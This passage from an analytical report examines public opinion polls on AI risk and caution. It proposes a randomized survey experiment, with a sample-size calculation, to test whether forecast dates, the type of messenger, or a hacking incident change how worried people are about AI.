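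Whether people expect AI to affect their own lives may matter more than the date. In Quinnipiac's 2023 poll, 54% thought AI would threaten humanity, yet 77% of people with jobs were not worried about AI replacing them. In October 2026, 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally. Among people concerned for society, heavy AI users seem more likely than light users to be concerned for themselves too. In a July 2026 bulletin, the Phoenix Center estimates the shares at about 51% and 41%.

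Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, blame the weak response to extinction warnings on three barriers: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in the warnings that relates to their own lives. An earlier date removes none of these barriers. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press could easily picture self-driving trucks taking his job. He didn't mention when robots might kill people, but said of the danger, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

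Support for caution is also weaker than the largest majorities suggest. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said that developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that in June 2024, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over being first with very powerful AI. But in an earlier Public First poll, only 35% chose responsible development "even if this meant other countries like China taking the lead", while 43% chose staying at the frontier. CBS found that most Americans want slower development and also want the United States to develop AI faster than China.

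### Incidents, warnings or dates

The polls cannot show which of the summer's events affected opinion, if any did. The hacking incident was already public when Reuters/Ipsos took its August poll, so it cannot by itself explain the three-point rise in September. The warnings fit that timing better, and 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But the rise may be due to chance, and many people may have taken the warnings seriously only because of the incident.

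The warnings also contained dates. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. But company heads had been giving early dates since at least 2024 without any sudden jump in concern, so an early date on its own is the least likely explanation. A date may still persuade people when the speaker has given up a job to announce it.

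An experiment could separate these influences by varying them independently. Participants would read that AI may arrive in 2028, 2035 or 2060, or would read no date. At random, half of each group would read about job loss and half about losing control of AI, half would hear from a company head and half from a scientist with no stake in AI, and half would first read about the hacking incident. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, each of the four date groups would need about

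2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 1,570

people, or about 6,300 in all. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on AI and jobs, so a sample of that size is practical. They also recorded whether people signed online petitions, which requires slightly more commitment than ticking a box.

After showing participants an earlier forecast, researchers would have to ask which date they now believed. If participants accepted the earlier date but were no more worried, distance in time would not be what kept their concern low. If they rejected the date, the problem would be the forecast's credibility, and publishing even earlier forecasts could make it worse. The researchers should also ask people to name the country's main problems before mentioning AI, and repeat the question a month later.

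Researchers cannot assign a real hacking incident at random, but they could compare people's answers before and after the next one. Before it happens, they would need to start asking the same few thousand people every month when they expect AI to exceed human intelligence and how much it worries them.
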